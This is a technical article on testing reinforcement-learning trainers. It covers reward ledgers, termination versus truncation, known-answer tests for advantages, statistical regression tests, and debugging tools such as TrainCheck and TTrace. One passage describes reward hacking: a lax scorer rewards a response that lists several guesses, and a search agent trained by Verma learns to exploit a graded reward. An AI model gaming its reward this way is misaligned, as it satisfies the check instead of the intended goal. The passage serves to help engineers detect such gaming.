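Gou and Lu used the ledger on three tasks, where it caught all 585 faulty runs and located the first wrong value in each. They acknowledge that this detection rate follows from their definition of a boundary fault as a difference between the two records. The more informative results are that the ledger raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault and added a median of 3 per cent to training time on the pendulum. Comparing final weights did almost as well, but it needs a second run that is bitwise deterministic, and it failed as a test when the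 environment ran on a different machine.

Learning curves were poor at revealing faults because variation between random seeds hides small ones. On the pendulum task, one wrong value changed the final return by a median of 15, while the standard deviation between seeds was 11. The comparison with other seeds wrongly flagged one of 40 fault-free runs.

Many of the faults did little damage to the policy. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both curve checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. The logs, however, could be misleading. When every reward on the pendulum became zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible score, while the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

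These tasks give a reward at every step, and Gou and Lu warn that their findings about harm may not hold when rewards are rare. A reasoning model usually gets one reward for a whole response. If the only correct response in a group of four loses its reward, all four rewards are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

An engineer could build a similar ledger for a language-model trainer. The environment would save each tool result, reward and reason for stopping under the ID of its response, and the trainer would save the corresponding values from its batch under the same ID. A missing reward should stop the run rather than default to zero, because zero is also the reward for a wrong answer. Gou and Lu's software never fills in a missing step, and it stops the run if it loses the connection to an environment. Their list of faults from practice includes one in RLlib, an RL library,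 where an agent without a final observation got a reward of 0 instead of the environment's reward.

A quicker test for mixed-up rewards replaces the scoring program with one that returns the number of tokens the rollout engine sampled for each response. In the trainer, each response's reward should then equal the sum of its mask, which is 24 for the calculator conversation. The test catches a reward attached to the wrong response unless the two responses have the same number of sampled tokens, and it usually catches a wrong mask too.

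### Faults in the logged returns

The ledger can't detect mistakes that the trainer makes later, when it adds up rewards for its log. In RLlib 2.53, for example, when several agents shared one policy module, the module's logged return was only one agent's return instead of the sum. Two agents with returns of 3 and 5 should give 8, but the logged return would be 3 or 5. This fault need not affect the gradients, but anyone who used the logged return to choose a checkpoint would ignore one of the agents.

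Gou and Lu found a related fault in version 1.3 of Gymnasium, the usual Python interface for simulated environments. They tested its episode counter on an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then stops, so every episode has a return of 15 and a length of 5. In the mode that resets an environment within the same step, the counter recorded each environment's first episode correctly but gave every later one a return of 14 and a length of 4. Because the five rewards differ, the return of 14 also shows that the missing reward was the first one. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* had listed the counter as supporting this mode. Version 1.4 fixed the fault.

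Gou and Lu injected two log faults, and comparing the trainer's log with a record kept on the environment's side caught both. A record kept on the trainer's side can't catch a fault in the data the trainer receives, because the record would contain the same wrong values.

### Termination and truncation

An episode can end because the task is over or because an outside limit interrupts it. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* calls the first *termination* and the second *truncation*. After a termination, no more rewards follow, so the return contains only the rewards received. After a truncation, a trainer with a critic should add to it the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed, which is called *bootstrapping*.

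Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an episode stops after two steps. The critic values the final state at 10, which is correct for an agent that would continue for ever, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The return from the first step is

$$\text{terminated: } 1+0.9\times1=1.9\qquad\text{truncated: } 1+0.9\times1+0.9^2\times10=10$$

If the trainer treats the time limit as a termination, the critic will learn a value of 1.9 for the starting state instead of 10. An engineer can check for this error by running the trainer's return function on these two steps once with each flag and comparing the results.

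The test is more useful if the next episode starts in a state with a different value, say 4. Many environments reset automatically, and the first observation of the new episode can overwrite the last observation of the old one. Gou and Lu cite a bug of this kind in SuperSuit, a library of environment wrappers. A trainer that bootstraps from the new episode would compute 1.9 + 0.81 × 4 = 5.14, so getting that result would point to this mistake.

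Before version 0.26, Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used a single `done` flag for both termination and truncation. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* attributes the errors in many tutorials to missing documentation about the difference. The newer interface returns a separate flag for each, but a program can still combine them.

Learning curves are a poor test for this fault. In Gou and Lu's pendulum experiments, neither learning-curve check detected it, even when every time limit was labeled as a termination. The fault matters more on other tasks. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the time limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, and the method significantly outperformed standard PPO.

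Bootstrapping at a time limit is wrong when the limit is part of the task. If an agent has exactly 300 steps to travel as far as possible, the trainer should treat the limit as a termination. Pardo and colleagues show that the agent also needs the remaining time as an input. When given it, their agent learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode.

For language models, the usual limit is a maximum number of tokens. GRPO has no critic to bootstrap from, and a response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer normally scores zero. In PPO, running out of tokens should count as a termination if users will face the same limit, because it is then a real failure. If the limit only saves memory during training, running out should count as a truncation.

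### Known-answer tests for advantages

The function that turns rewards into advantages needs no model, so it is one of the easiest parts of a trainer to test. In rLLM, an RL library for language agents, such a function receives only arrays of rewards, one for each group. The following test uses two groups of four responses in alternating order. The first has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and every response in the second has a reward of 1:

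```python
close = torch.testing.assert_close
rewards = torch.tensor([1., 1., 0., 1., 0., 1., 0., 1.])
groups = torch.tensor([0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1])
adv = trainer_advantages(rewards, groups)

hand = torch.tensor([1.5, -0.5, -0.5, -0.5])        # dividing by G - 1
close(adv[groups == 0], hand, atol=1e-3, rtol=0)
close(adv[groups == 1], torch.zeros(4), atol=1e-3, rtol=0)
close(trainer_advantages(1 - rewards, groups), -adv, atol=1e-3, rtol=0)
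```

The expected advantages depend on the algorithm. A trainer that divides by the standard deviation, computed with G in the denominator, should give 1.73 and −0.58. One that only subtracts the mean reward should give 0.75 and −0.25. verl offers several advantage estimators, so the test has to specify which one the trainer uses.

The alternating order tests whether the trainer groups rewards by their labels. A trainer that ignores them and takes the first four rewards as one group would normalise 1, 1, 0 and 1 together, giving the second response an advantage of 0.5 instead of zero.

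The last assertion swaps right and wrong answers, which should flip the sign of every advantage. It needs no hand-computed values, so it can also run on hundreds of random groups. It would not detect a function that returns every advantage with the wrong sign, because swapping the rewards would still flip the signs. The equal-reward group would also miss that error, and only the hand-computed values would expose it.

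The test for equal rewards should also use a fraction such as 0.1, which a computer can't store exactly. Adding eight such rewards one after another in float32 gives a mean that is too high by about 7 × 10⁻⁹. The standard deviation is then about the same size instead of zero, so the advantages depend on the small constant in the denominator. A constant of 10⁻⁶ gives advantages of about −0.007, which is harmless, but 10⁻⁸ gives about −0.4, and the trainer would discourage eight equally good responses because of a rounding error.

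None of these tests can show that the reward measures the intended behaviour. If the scoring program accepts any response that contains the correct number, "The answer is 3, 4 or 5" would earn a reward of 1 for the question about 2+2. The mask and advantages would be correct, and the ledger would show that the reward arrived unchanged, but the trainer would teach the model to list guesses.

Known-answer tests can also check the scoring program, if a person writes responses that should pass and responses that should fail, including guesses like this one. These tests cover only the tricks that somebody thought of. Some rewards are harder to exploit than others. When Verma trained a model to draw a box around an object in a picture, the reward was the overlap with the correct box, which is hard to raise without finding the object. Verma's search agent had a graded reward that was further from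 the real goal, and the model learned to exploit it. An engineer is more likely to notice such behaviour by reading the highest-scoring responses than by adding another assertion to the trainer.

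## Reproducing a reference learning curve

The checks described so far each test one part of the trainer, while a *learning-curve test* runs the whole program. An engineer trains a fixed model on fixed data with fixed settings, then compares the result with a recorded run. The test is slow and noisy, and a failure gives few clues to the cause.

The recording should include the reward, response length and entropy at every step, and the score on a separate evaluation set at regular intervals. It has to come from the same recipe as the run being checked, because healthy curves can look very different from one recipe to another. When Limozin and colleagues applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT, the average response shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. In the mixed-policy runs on the same problems, responses grew longer.

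The first point on each curve is useful because it comes before any update. In the same experiments, RL runs that began from a checkpoint damaged by the two SFT bugs had a lower reward from the start. A gap at step 0 therefore points to the checkpoint, the prompts or the scoring program rather than the RL updates. The recording should also include the hardware, because the number of machines affects the reported gradient norm. Limozin and colleagues ran all their OpenRLHF variants on a single machine for this reason.

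### Recorded runs in deep RL

Researchers working on games and simulated robots learned early that a published formula is not enough to reproduce a published curve. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared PPO with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older algorithm that limits the size of each update with an explicit KL constraint. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as scaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The average rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, were:

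| Algorithm | Without the additions | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| PPO | 2,142 | 2,513 |

The additions raised the score by about 400 points, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised it by at most 100. An engineer who implemented PPO exactly as the paper describes it would probably have fallen short of the reference and searched for a bug that didn't exist. Real bugs were also easy to miss. Engstrom et al. thank a colleague for finding one in their first implementation.

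Even the official PPO code has more than one possible reference curve. The ICLR Blog Track guide lists three scores for it on the video game Breakout. The original paper reported 274.8, a benchmark of a 2018 version reported 114.3, and the guide's own run of the final version, from 2020, scored 409.3. The guide uses the final version as its reference. Two other libraries that closely follow that version, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, reported about 398 and 402. The guide therefore suggests as a rule of thumb that a faithful PPO implementation should reach 400 on Breakout, which takes about four hours.

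Papers usually publish a smoothed plot without the numbers behind it. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) collects the raw data of nearly 25,000 runs, which took 72,000 hours in total. Each run comes with its settings, the exact versions of the libraries it used, and the command and random seed needed to repeat it.

CleanRL, a library that keeps each algorithm in a single file, uses this archive for regression tests. A contributor who changes an algorithm trains it with three seeds on each task, and a script labels the runs with the number of the proposed change. A second command plots the new runs against earlier ones. If there is no regression, the contributor updates the published results and marks the new runs as the latest reference.

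Developers have applied the same tool to language models. *Regression Report*, hosted by the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases, compares a new implementation with recorded runs of lm-human-preferences, OpenAI's early code for training language models on human preferences. The plots cover the score, KL divergence, entropy and several parts of the loss. Another report on the site compares two sets of runs from a TRL project in the same way.

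### Comparing a seeded run exactly

If two programs use the same random seed and perform the same calculations, their learning curves should be identical. The ICLR Blog Track guide recommends seeding everything and finding the first point where a new implementation differs from the reference, by comparing the environment's observations, then the sampled actions, then the sum of the critic's values, and so on. The guide's developers found a bug in their own code this way. The method needs only one run and narrows down where the fault is.

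Engineers can rarely compare language-model trainers exactly over a whole run, because small rounding differences soon lead to different responses. Without an exact engine such as VeXact, they can feed saved responses from the reference run to both versions of the trainer for a few steps and compare the results, with a small tolerance for the gradients.

An exact comparison also fails after some harmless changes. If new code draws one extra random number to shuffle the prompts, every later draw changes, and the two runs diverge even though both are correct. The engineer then has to compare the runs statistically.

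### How many runs a statistical comparison needs

Correct runs with different seeds end with different scores, so a test has to distinguish a fault from this ordinary variation. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the engineer wants to detect a difference of δ between the old and new code. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs approximately

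$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. The OpenRLHF repairs that Limozin and colleagues measured show how much the answer can vary. The formula uses a normal distribution, while the last column uses the t distribution, which allows for having to estimate σ from the same few runs:

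| Repair | Gain in score | σ | Runs per version, formula | Runs per version, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with the optimizer bug still present | 0.8 | 0.85 | 18 | 19 |
| Averaging, with the optimizer already repaired | 0.6 | 0.32 | 5 | 6 |
| Optimizer | 5.1 | 0.63 | 1 | 2 |

Two runs of each version are enough to detect the optimizer bug. But even with three runs of each, a t-test would detect the 0.8-point averaging effect only about 15 per cent of the time. Checking individual benchmarks would not have helped much, because two of the six scores fell slightly after the averaging repair.

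The formula underestimates the smallest detectable difference when n is small. With three runs per version and a σ of 0.85, it gives 1.9 points, but a t-test can reliably detect only differences of 2.6 points or more. The estimate of σ is also uncertain because it comes from only two groups of three runs. A 95 per cent confidence interval around it would put the required number of runs anywhere between 7 and about 150, so the figure of 18 is best read as showing only that many more than three runs are needed.

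Finding no significant difference does not rule out a regression. One of CleanRL's examples compares two versions of an algorithm on Hopper, with scores of 1,007 ± 148 and 1,126 ± 278. If these are means and standard deviations over three seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 624 points to a gain of 386, so the result is compatible with both no change and a loss of more than half of the score.

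A safer test passes only if the data rule out an unacceptable loss:

```python
# final scores, one number per training run
result = scipy.stats.ttest_ind(new, reference, equal_var=False)
interval = result.confidence_interval(0.95)
assert interval.low > -largest_acceptable_drop
```

With too few runs, the interval is wide and this test fails, so the engineer has to collect more data before accepting the change. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, is easier to pass with fewer runs.

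**Choosing the task.** Detecting a drop in performance takes far fewer runs on a task whose scores vary little between seeds. In the ICLR Blog Track guide's results, the official PPO scored 409 ± 31 on Breakout and 2,149 ± 1,166 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. If these spreads are standard deviations, detecting a 10 per cent drop would take 9 runs of each version on Breakout and about 460 on HalfCheetah.

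The task also has to be sensitive to the change. Huang and colleagues changed how PPO calculates its critic's targets and compared three new runs per task with recorded ones. Performance got worse on the Atari games but stayed about the same on the simulated physics tasks, so a regression test that used only the physics tasks would have missed the change.

Reusing a large archive of reference runs roughly halves the number of new runs needed, because it almost eliminates the uncertainty about the reference. Detecting the averaging bug would then take about 9 new runs. This works only if the archived runs used the same settings and library versions as the new ones.

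RLiable, a library that Agarwal and colleagues released in 2021 for comparing algorithms from only a few runs, combines scores from several tasks. It calculates confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each task and recalculates the overall score. Huang and colleagues used RLiable to combine scores from 15 tasks. The bootstrap is much less reliable on one task with three runs, because three scores allow only ten different resamples and the interval tends to be too narrow.

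Scores from six benchmarks on the same trained language model are not independent, because a bad seed can lower all of them at once. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole training runs, keeping each run's benchmark scores together. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. It summarizes typical performance well, but it can hide a bug that makes one run in eight collapse, so a regression test should also check the worst run.

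### A task with a known attainable score

A third approach avoids the reference run by choosing problems that a model should be able to master if its trainer is correct. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* builds such a dataset, which it calls a sanity test, from MATH, a collection of competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote 40 answers to each problem, and the dataset contains the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

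The lower limit removes problems that the model can't solve, and probably most of those with a wrong answer key. The upper limit removes easy problems, which would waste computing time. In theory, a reliable algorithm should reach 100 per cent accuracy on what remains, and the suggested pass mark is 95 per cent. This is accuracy on the training problems, so a model could pass partly by memorizing answers. That is acceptable because the purpose is to find out whether training can raise the reward, not whether the model generalizes.

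The experiments used 64 problems per step with eight responses each, so one pass through the dataset takes about 23 steps. They ran in both verl and Oat, another RL library:

| Method | Number format | Highest accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | bfloat16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token weights | bfloat16 | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with rejection of whole responses | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
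| Policy gradient with importance weights | float16 | 99% | Stable |

With float16, GRPO (here the Dr. GRPO variant) performed about as well as the other methods, so its failure in bfloat16 came from the numerical mismatch rather than its formula. The sanity test was designed to evaluate algorithms, but this result shows that the test can also expose problems in a trainer.

One run can be enough, because the gap between 73 and 99 per cent is much larger than the seed variation in Limozin and colleagues' experiments. The engineer should still average over several steps, because at 95 per cent accuracy, the accuracy measured on a single step of 512 responses has a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with 0.2 points for a full pass through the dataset.

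The pass mark applies only to the model used to select the problems. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reused the 1,460 problems with Qwen3-1.7B, and its run with VeXact levelled off at a reward of around 0.93. If the reward is the share of correct answers, the healthiest run in that study would have failed. A team that trains another model should use that model to select new problems, then confirm the pass mark on a trusted configuration.

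A run with a fault that only slows learning can still reach the pass mark. Recording the step at which accuracy first exceeds 90 per cent helps reveal such faults, because a new version that takes twice as long is worth investigating. According to the paper that introduced the test, failing it is strong evidence of a flaw, but passing doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will work elsewhere.

### False passes

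A learning-curve test can pass because the reference has the same bug as the trainer being tested. For example, verl and OpenRLHF once shared an averaging bug. Sometimes developers copy an error on purpose. The ICLR Blog Track guide notes that the official PPO code doesn't bootstrap when a time limit cuts an episode short, although it should. The guide's own code repeats this mistake to reproduce the official results.

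Tuning can also hide a fault. Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping, PPO's defining feature, and then searched for the best settings for the altered algorithm. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, it scored 831 and normal PPO scored 806, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the final reward did not reveal that clipping was missing. On another robot, Walker2d, the version without clipping scored 2,867 and normal PPO scored 3,292, so testing on a second task would have exposed the difference.

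Two errors can also compensate for each other. Suppose a bug makes every update half as large as it should be, and an engineer doubles the learning rate because training seems slow. The curve then matches the reference. When somebody later fixes the bug, the updates become twice as large as intended and the test fails, although the code is now correct. A regression test should therefore use the reference run's settings without retuning them. If a fix makes the curve worse, the engineer should check whether someone chose the settings while the bug was present.

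### False alarms

Wrong settings can produce the same final score as a bug. Limozin and colleagues repeated SRFT's SFT baseline with its published settings, which combined the low learning rate with a batch twice as large as theirs. The correct trainer scored 53.8 with their own settings but 48.3 with SRFT's, the same score as OpenRLHF with both bugs. From the final score alone, an engineer could not have known whether to look for a fault in the code or in the configuration file.

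Differences in hardware and software versions also cause false alarms. Huang and colleagues describe a comparison of distributed RL programs in which moolib's learning curves varied markedly between hardware configurations, even with identical settings. Published PPO scores for simulated robots come from three versions of the environments, so they are not directly comparable. A language-model trainer depends on even more outside software, including the rollout engine, the chat template and the scoring program.

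When a test fails after both a library upgrade and a change to the trainer, the engineer should rerun the old trainer code with the new libraries. If the old code also scores lower than before, the cause is the upgrade and not the change to the trainer. An archived curve can't separate the two, which is a good reason to keep the old code runnable.

A single unlucky seed can also cause a false alarm. The ICLR Blog Track guide attributes most of an apparent drop on the game BeamRider to one bad seed. Testing several metrics makes false alarms more likely. If an engineer tests reward, length, entropy and evaluation score separately at the 5 per cent level, and the four tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent. Choosing one metric in advance to decide the result avoids this increase, and the others can help explain a failure.

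### Costs and schedule

The runs in Open RL Benchmark took just under three hours on average, so repeating a few of them is practical. Training language models takes much more compute. Limozin and colleagues estimate that SFT followed by 50 RL steps on their 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. An A100 GPU running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 80 hours, and probably longer because generating text uses a GPU less efficiently. Running each of two versions eighteen times would take around 2,900 GPU hours.

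Short runs can still be informative. In 50 steps of RL at five times the normal learning rate, Limozin and colleagues' model reached 55.6 on mathematics, which was about 70 per cent of the improvement that the full 500 steps gave. Such a run would reveal a trainer that has stopped learning, but not one that becomes unstable later. Several runs with a numerical mismatch failed only after a long time:

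| Model and method | When the run began to fail |
|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B, GRPO | About step 150 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | Step 280 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO with LoRA | About step 600 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO with recomputation | Within 650 steps, then again after step 1,610 |

The last run partly recovered between its two declines, so a test that checked the reward at only one step could have missed the first decline.

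Given these costs, a reasonable schedule runs the cheap tests often and saves the expensive ones for changes that could affect stability:

| When | Run | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | A few steps of a small model on saved responses | Losses and gradients match the recording within a small tolerance |
| Every night | About 100 steps on a very easy task, such as writing the shortest possible response | The reward reaches its known maximum |
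| Every week, and after upgrading a library | One run on a sanity-test dataset | Accuracy reaches the level of a trusted run in a similar number of steps |
| Before a release or a published comparison | The full recipe with at least three seeds | The confidence interval excludes an unacceptable drop |
| After changing the rollout engine, number formats or loss | One run at least as long as the longest planned training run | The reward does not collapse |

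In the fourth row, three seeds are enough to detect only large effects. If a team needs to detect a drop of less than a point, testing the loss and gradients directly will usually take less compute than adding seeds.

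## Tools that generate checks automatically

A hand-written test only covers properties somebody has thought of. The micro-batch test, for example, would have caught DeepSpeed's lost gradients, but only if someone had first realised that splitting a batch should not change its gradient. Two research tools from 2025 partly automate this step. TrainCheck, from the University of Michigan, infers invariants from recordings of working programs. TTrace, from New York University and Amazon Web Services, compares the intermediate results of a distributed training program with those of a simpler program the engineer trusts.

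### How TrainCheck infers an invariant

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates TrainCheck with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. Training used tensor parallelism, which splits large weight matrices between GPUs. Small layers such as LayerNorm, which rescales values inside the model, are not worth splitting, so every GPU keeps a full copy, and these copies must stay identical.

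A bug in DeepSpeed's bfloat16 optimizer clipped the gradients of the copied layers on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers found the problem after 10 days while investigating something else. The damage appears when the copies are merged into a single checkpoint. In a small reproduction of the bug, merging after 2,000 iterations raised the test loss by 2.7 per cent, and merging after 4,000 raised it by 4.7 per cent.

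TrainCheck first records a run of a correct program so that it can infer an invariant that catches this bug. It wraps the functions of libraries such as PyTorch and logs each call, each change to the model or optimizer, and context such as the iteration and GPU number. Saving every tensor would take too much space, so it saves a *hash*, a short code computed from the tensor's contents. Comparing hashes shows whether two tensors are identical, but not how much they differ.

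TrainCheck then looks for relations that fit one of five templates:

| Template | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two values stay equal, even as they change | Copies of a LayerNorm weight on two GPUs |
| EventContain | One event happens during another | `Optimizer.step` changes the weights |
| APISequence | Certain calls all occur, in a fixed order | `zero_grad` comes before `backward` |
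| APIArg | An argument is the same in every call, or always different | Each data-loading process gets its own random seed |
| APIOutput | A function's result meets a constraint | An image processor returns as many images as it received |

For BLOOM, the candidate relation is that two weight tensors are equal, which is false for most pairs because most weights are split between GPUs. TrainCheck therefore sorts the recorded pairs into those that match and those that don't, and looks for conditions that separate them. In a simplified example, the matching pair has three properties: the weights are not split, they sit on different GPUs of a tensor-parallel group, and they are stored in GPU memory. The pairs that don't match are also stored in GPU memory, so TrainCheck drops that condition and keeps the other two.

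If no set of conditions separates the groups, TrainCheck discards the relation as a coincidence. Older tools for inferring invariants often keep a relation only if it holds in enough cases. That rule would probably have discarded the relation that weights match, because the weights differed in 38 pairs for every pair that matched.

The last step checks a new run against the inferred invariants. For BLOOM, the invariants came from a correct example that trained in float16 with a different optimizer. Those about function calls did not apply to the bfloat16 optimizer, but the one about equal weights did. In the reproduction, clipping first took effect in the second iteration, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. Copies of the weights still matched across data-parallel GPUs, which process different examples with the same weights, and differed only within tensor-parallel groups.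 Within those groups, the invariant applied only to LayerNorm weights, so the report also pointed to the part of the optimizer at fault.

### TrainCheck's test on 20 errors

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors they had reproduced, 14 of which were not among the 88 they had studied when designing it. TrainCheck detected 18, each within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close to it in the other 8.

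Other detectors did much worse. Methods that look for spikes, missing trends or outliers in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm found two errors between them, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. PyTea and NeuRI, which check the shapes of tensors, found one.

In one of the two errors TrainCheck missed, a trainer miscalculated its total number of steps and stopped early. The total is an ordinary Python number, which TrainCheck doesn't track because doing so would slow training too much. In the other, a function saved an incomplete checkpoint. The damaged data existed only in a local variable, and TrainCheck doesn't track local variables either.

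The tool also helped diagnose six bugs in the Accelerate and DeepSpeed libraries. Users had already reported the symptoms on GitHub, but nobody knew the causes. Not all of them were silent, since one raised an error during initialization and two made training hang. The clearest silent case was a program that created its optimizer before preparing the model for several GPUs. The preparation replaced the model's weights with new ones, so the optimizer kept updating weights that the model no longer used.

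On 63 tutorial programs without known bugs, the false-alarm rate was below 2 per cent when TrainCheck learned from five or six similar programs and below 5 per cent when it learned from two or three. Even a low rate leaves many alarms to read when there are thousands of invariants. In the optimizer case, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which only 52 were real. Another 26 were easy to dismiss because they occurred only because the example program called ReLU and the user's model did not.

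Checking 100 randomly chosen invariants usually slowed training by less than 2 per cent, but in the worst case, a very small model, it slowed training by a factor of 1.6. Six example programs can produce about 3,000 invariants, so someone has to decide which 100 to check and may leave out one that would catch an error.

Detection also depends on the examples. The average detection rate for the 18 errors was 91 per cent with two earlier runs of the same program under other settings, and 76 per cent with five randomly chosen tutorials. One error involved DeepSpeed's mixture-of-experts code, which only one of the 15 available tutorials used.

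### How TTrace compares a distributed run with a trusted one

TTrace needs a trusted implementation of the same model, but not a collection of examples. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use a program that runs on one GPU, on the grounds that most mistakes come from dividing the work across several. TTrace gives this program and the one being tested the same initial weights and data, runs one training iteration in each, and compares the inputs, outputs and gradients of every part of the model.

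The two sets of tensors can't be compared directly. One GPU may hold half of a weight matrix, and its layer 0 may be layer 4 of the full model. The engineer therefore writes short annotations marking the dimension along which each tensor is split. TTrace uses them to reassemble the full tensors and match each one with its counterpart. Reassembly can itself expose a bug, for instance if two GPUs hold different versions of a gradient that should be identical.

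An error in an early layer affects everything after it, so a first comparison may flag most of the model. To find the source, TTrace runs the comparison again, giving each part the same generated tensor as input in both programs. Errors then can't spread, so only the faulty part still gives a different result.

In one case, a tensor-parallel program used a wrong mask when looking up word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Its loss and gradient-norm curves stayed close to those of the correct program for thousands of iterations. The losses differed by 3 per cent only after about 4,000 iterations, which took 6 hours and 40 minutes, whereas TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers, but the correct layers after them mostly absorbed it, which may be why it barely affected the loss.

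TTrace detected all 11 known bugs reproduced from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for distributed training, and its companion TransformerEngine. It found three more in a sweep over combinations of parallelism settings, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. Most of the 14 bugs produced wrong gradients, for example because the GPUs failed to synchronize the gradients of a LayerNorm layer.

### Separating rounding error from bugs

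TTrace has to allow for rounding, because splitting a calculation between GPUs changes the order of additions. It measures the difference between a reference tensor A and its counterpart B relative to the size of A:

$$\operatorname{err}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert A-B\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The natural unit for this error is *machine epsilon* ε, the relative error from rounding a single number, which is about 0.4 per cent for bfloat16.

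Jiang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how smoothly each layer responds to small changes, that the expected error after L layers grows at most in proportion to Lε. For the gradient of layer l, the bound is proportional to C^(L+1−l) ε, where C is a constant close to 1. For the first layer of a 128-layer model, the factor C^128 is about 3.6 if C is 1.01 but about 200,000 if C is 1.1, so the formula alone can't give a usable threshold.

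TTrace therefore measures a separate threshold for each tensor. It runs the trusted program twice, the second time with inputs randomly perturbed by about one ε, and records how much each tensor changes. If an attention layer's output changes by 0.6 per cent, a difference of about that size in the distributed program is probably due to rounding. This method doesn't require a second program already known to be correct.

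The bugs that the team plotted produced errors of around 100 ε, or roughly 40 per cent of the tensor's size, while rounding errors stayed within a small multiple of ε. Estimated rounding errors also stayed moderate in a model trained with 8-bit numbers. The gap makes these bugs easy to separate from noise, but it is little evidence that subtler bugs would be as easy to detect. The evaluation also includes no false-alarm rate to compare with TrainCheck's.

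### Exact comparison and inference engines

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reject tolerances altogether in *OpGuard*. They argue that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit but a sign of a serious bug in a loss, and that a tolerance loose enough to avoid false alarms can hide a few lost rows of a gradient. OpGuard controls the sources of randomness in two runs and finds the first operation whose results are not identical bit for bit. It is closer to a debugger than a routine test because it needs a reference run that engineers can make exactly match the run they are checking.

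TTrace checks a single iteration, so it could easily have missed the bug that motivated OpGuard. At ByteDance, a run on about a thousand GPUs triggered an alert on its gradient norm after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days on the problem without finding the cause. Two operations in a GPU kernel had interfered with each other and corrupted a few rows of the embedding gradient, but only for rare patterns of tokens. When the faulty and correct runs first diverged, their losses differed by 0.00001. ByteDance has since used OpGuard to diagnose 20 production bugs, including a difference in loss masks between two training frameworks.

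Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, apply a comparison like TTrace's to the rollout engines vLLM and SGLang, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. Their tool uses a language model to match up parts of the two programs, then computes an error ratio for each part:

$$R=\frac{\lVert X_{\text{engine}}-Y\rVert}{\lVert X_{\text{ref}}-Y\rVert}$$

Y is the reference's output in float32, and the two X tensors are the low-precision outputs of the engine and the reference. The published formula also adds a small constant to the denominator. If low precision changes the reference's output by 0.4 per cent and the engine's by 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 1.25. EKKA looks for the first part after which the ratio stays above 1.5. In correct parts, 99 per cent of ratios were at most 1.41, while those in faulty parts ranged from 3.1 to over 1,000.

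In tests on 17 real bugs, EKKA included the faulty part among its three suspects in 80 per cent of first attempts and cost about $30 per bug. It also diagnosed four unsolved errors, which the engines' developers confirmed. Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for faults in how an engine schedules and coordinates its work.

| Tool | What the engineer must supply | How it treats small numerical differences |
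|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | Correct programs that use the same features | Reports any difference between values that should be equal |
| TTrace | A trusted single-GPU version of the model, and annotations | Measures a tolerance for each tensor |
| OpGuard | A comparable run with randomness under control | Reports any difference |
| EKKA | A trusted implementation of the same model, and prompts that trigger the fault | Compares them with the reference's own rounding error |

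### What might carry over to RL

The published evaluations of TrainCheck and TTrace don't include an RL loop, so how well either tool would work on one has to be inferred from its design. ByteDance uses OpGuard for post-training, a term that can cover both supervised fine-tuning and RL.

The optimizer and the parallel code should be the easiest parts to check, because an RL trainer shares them with ordinary training. In both, copies of a weight must match, and the optimizer must update the weights that the model uses. If TTrace supported DeepSpeed, it could probably have detected the lost gradients. Losing two of the four gradients at right angles in the earlier example gives a relative error of 71 per cent. TrainCheck would have had less evidence, because the optimizer still ran and changed the weights. It could have detected that the program no longer called the copying function for every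 micro-batch, but only if its examples came from a version that did.

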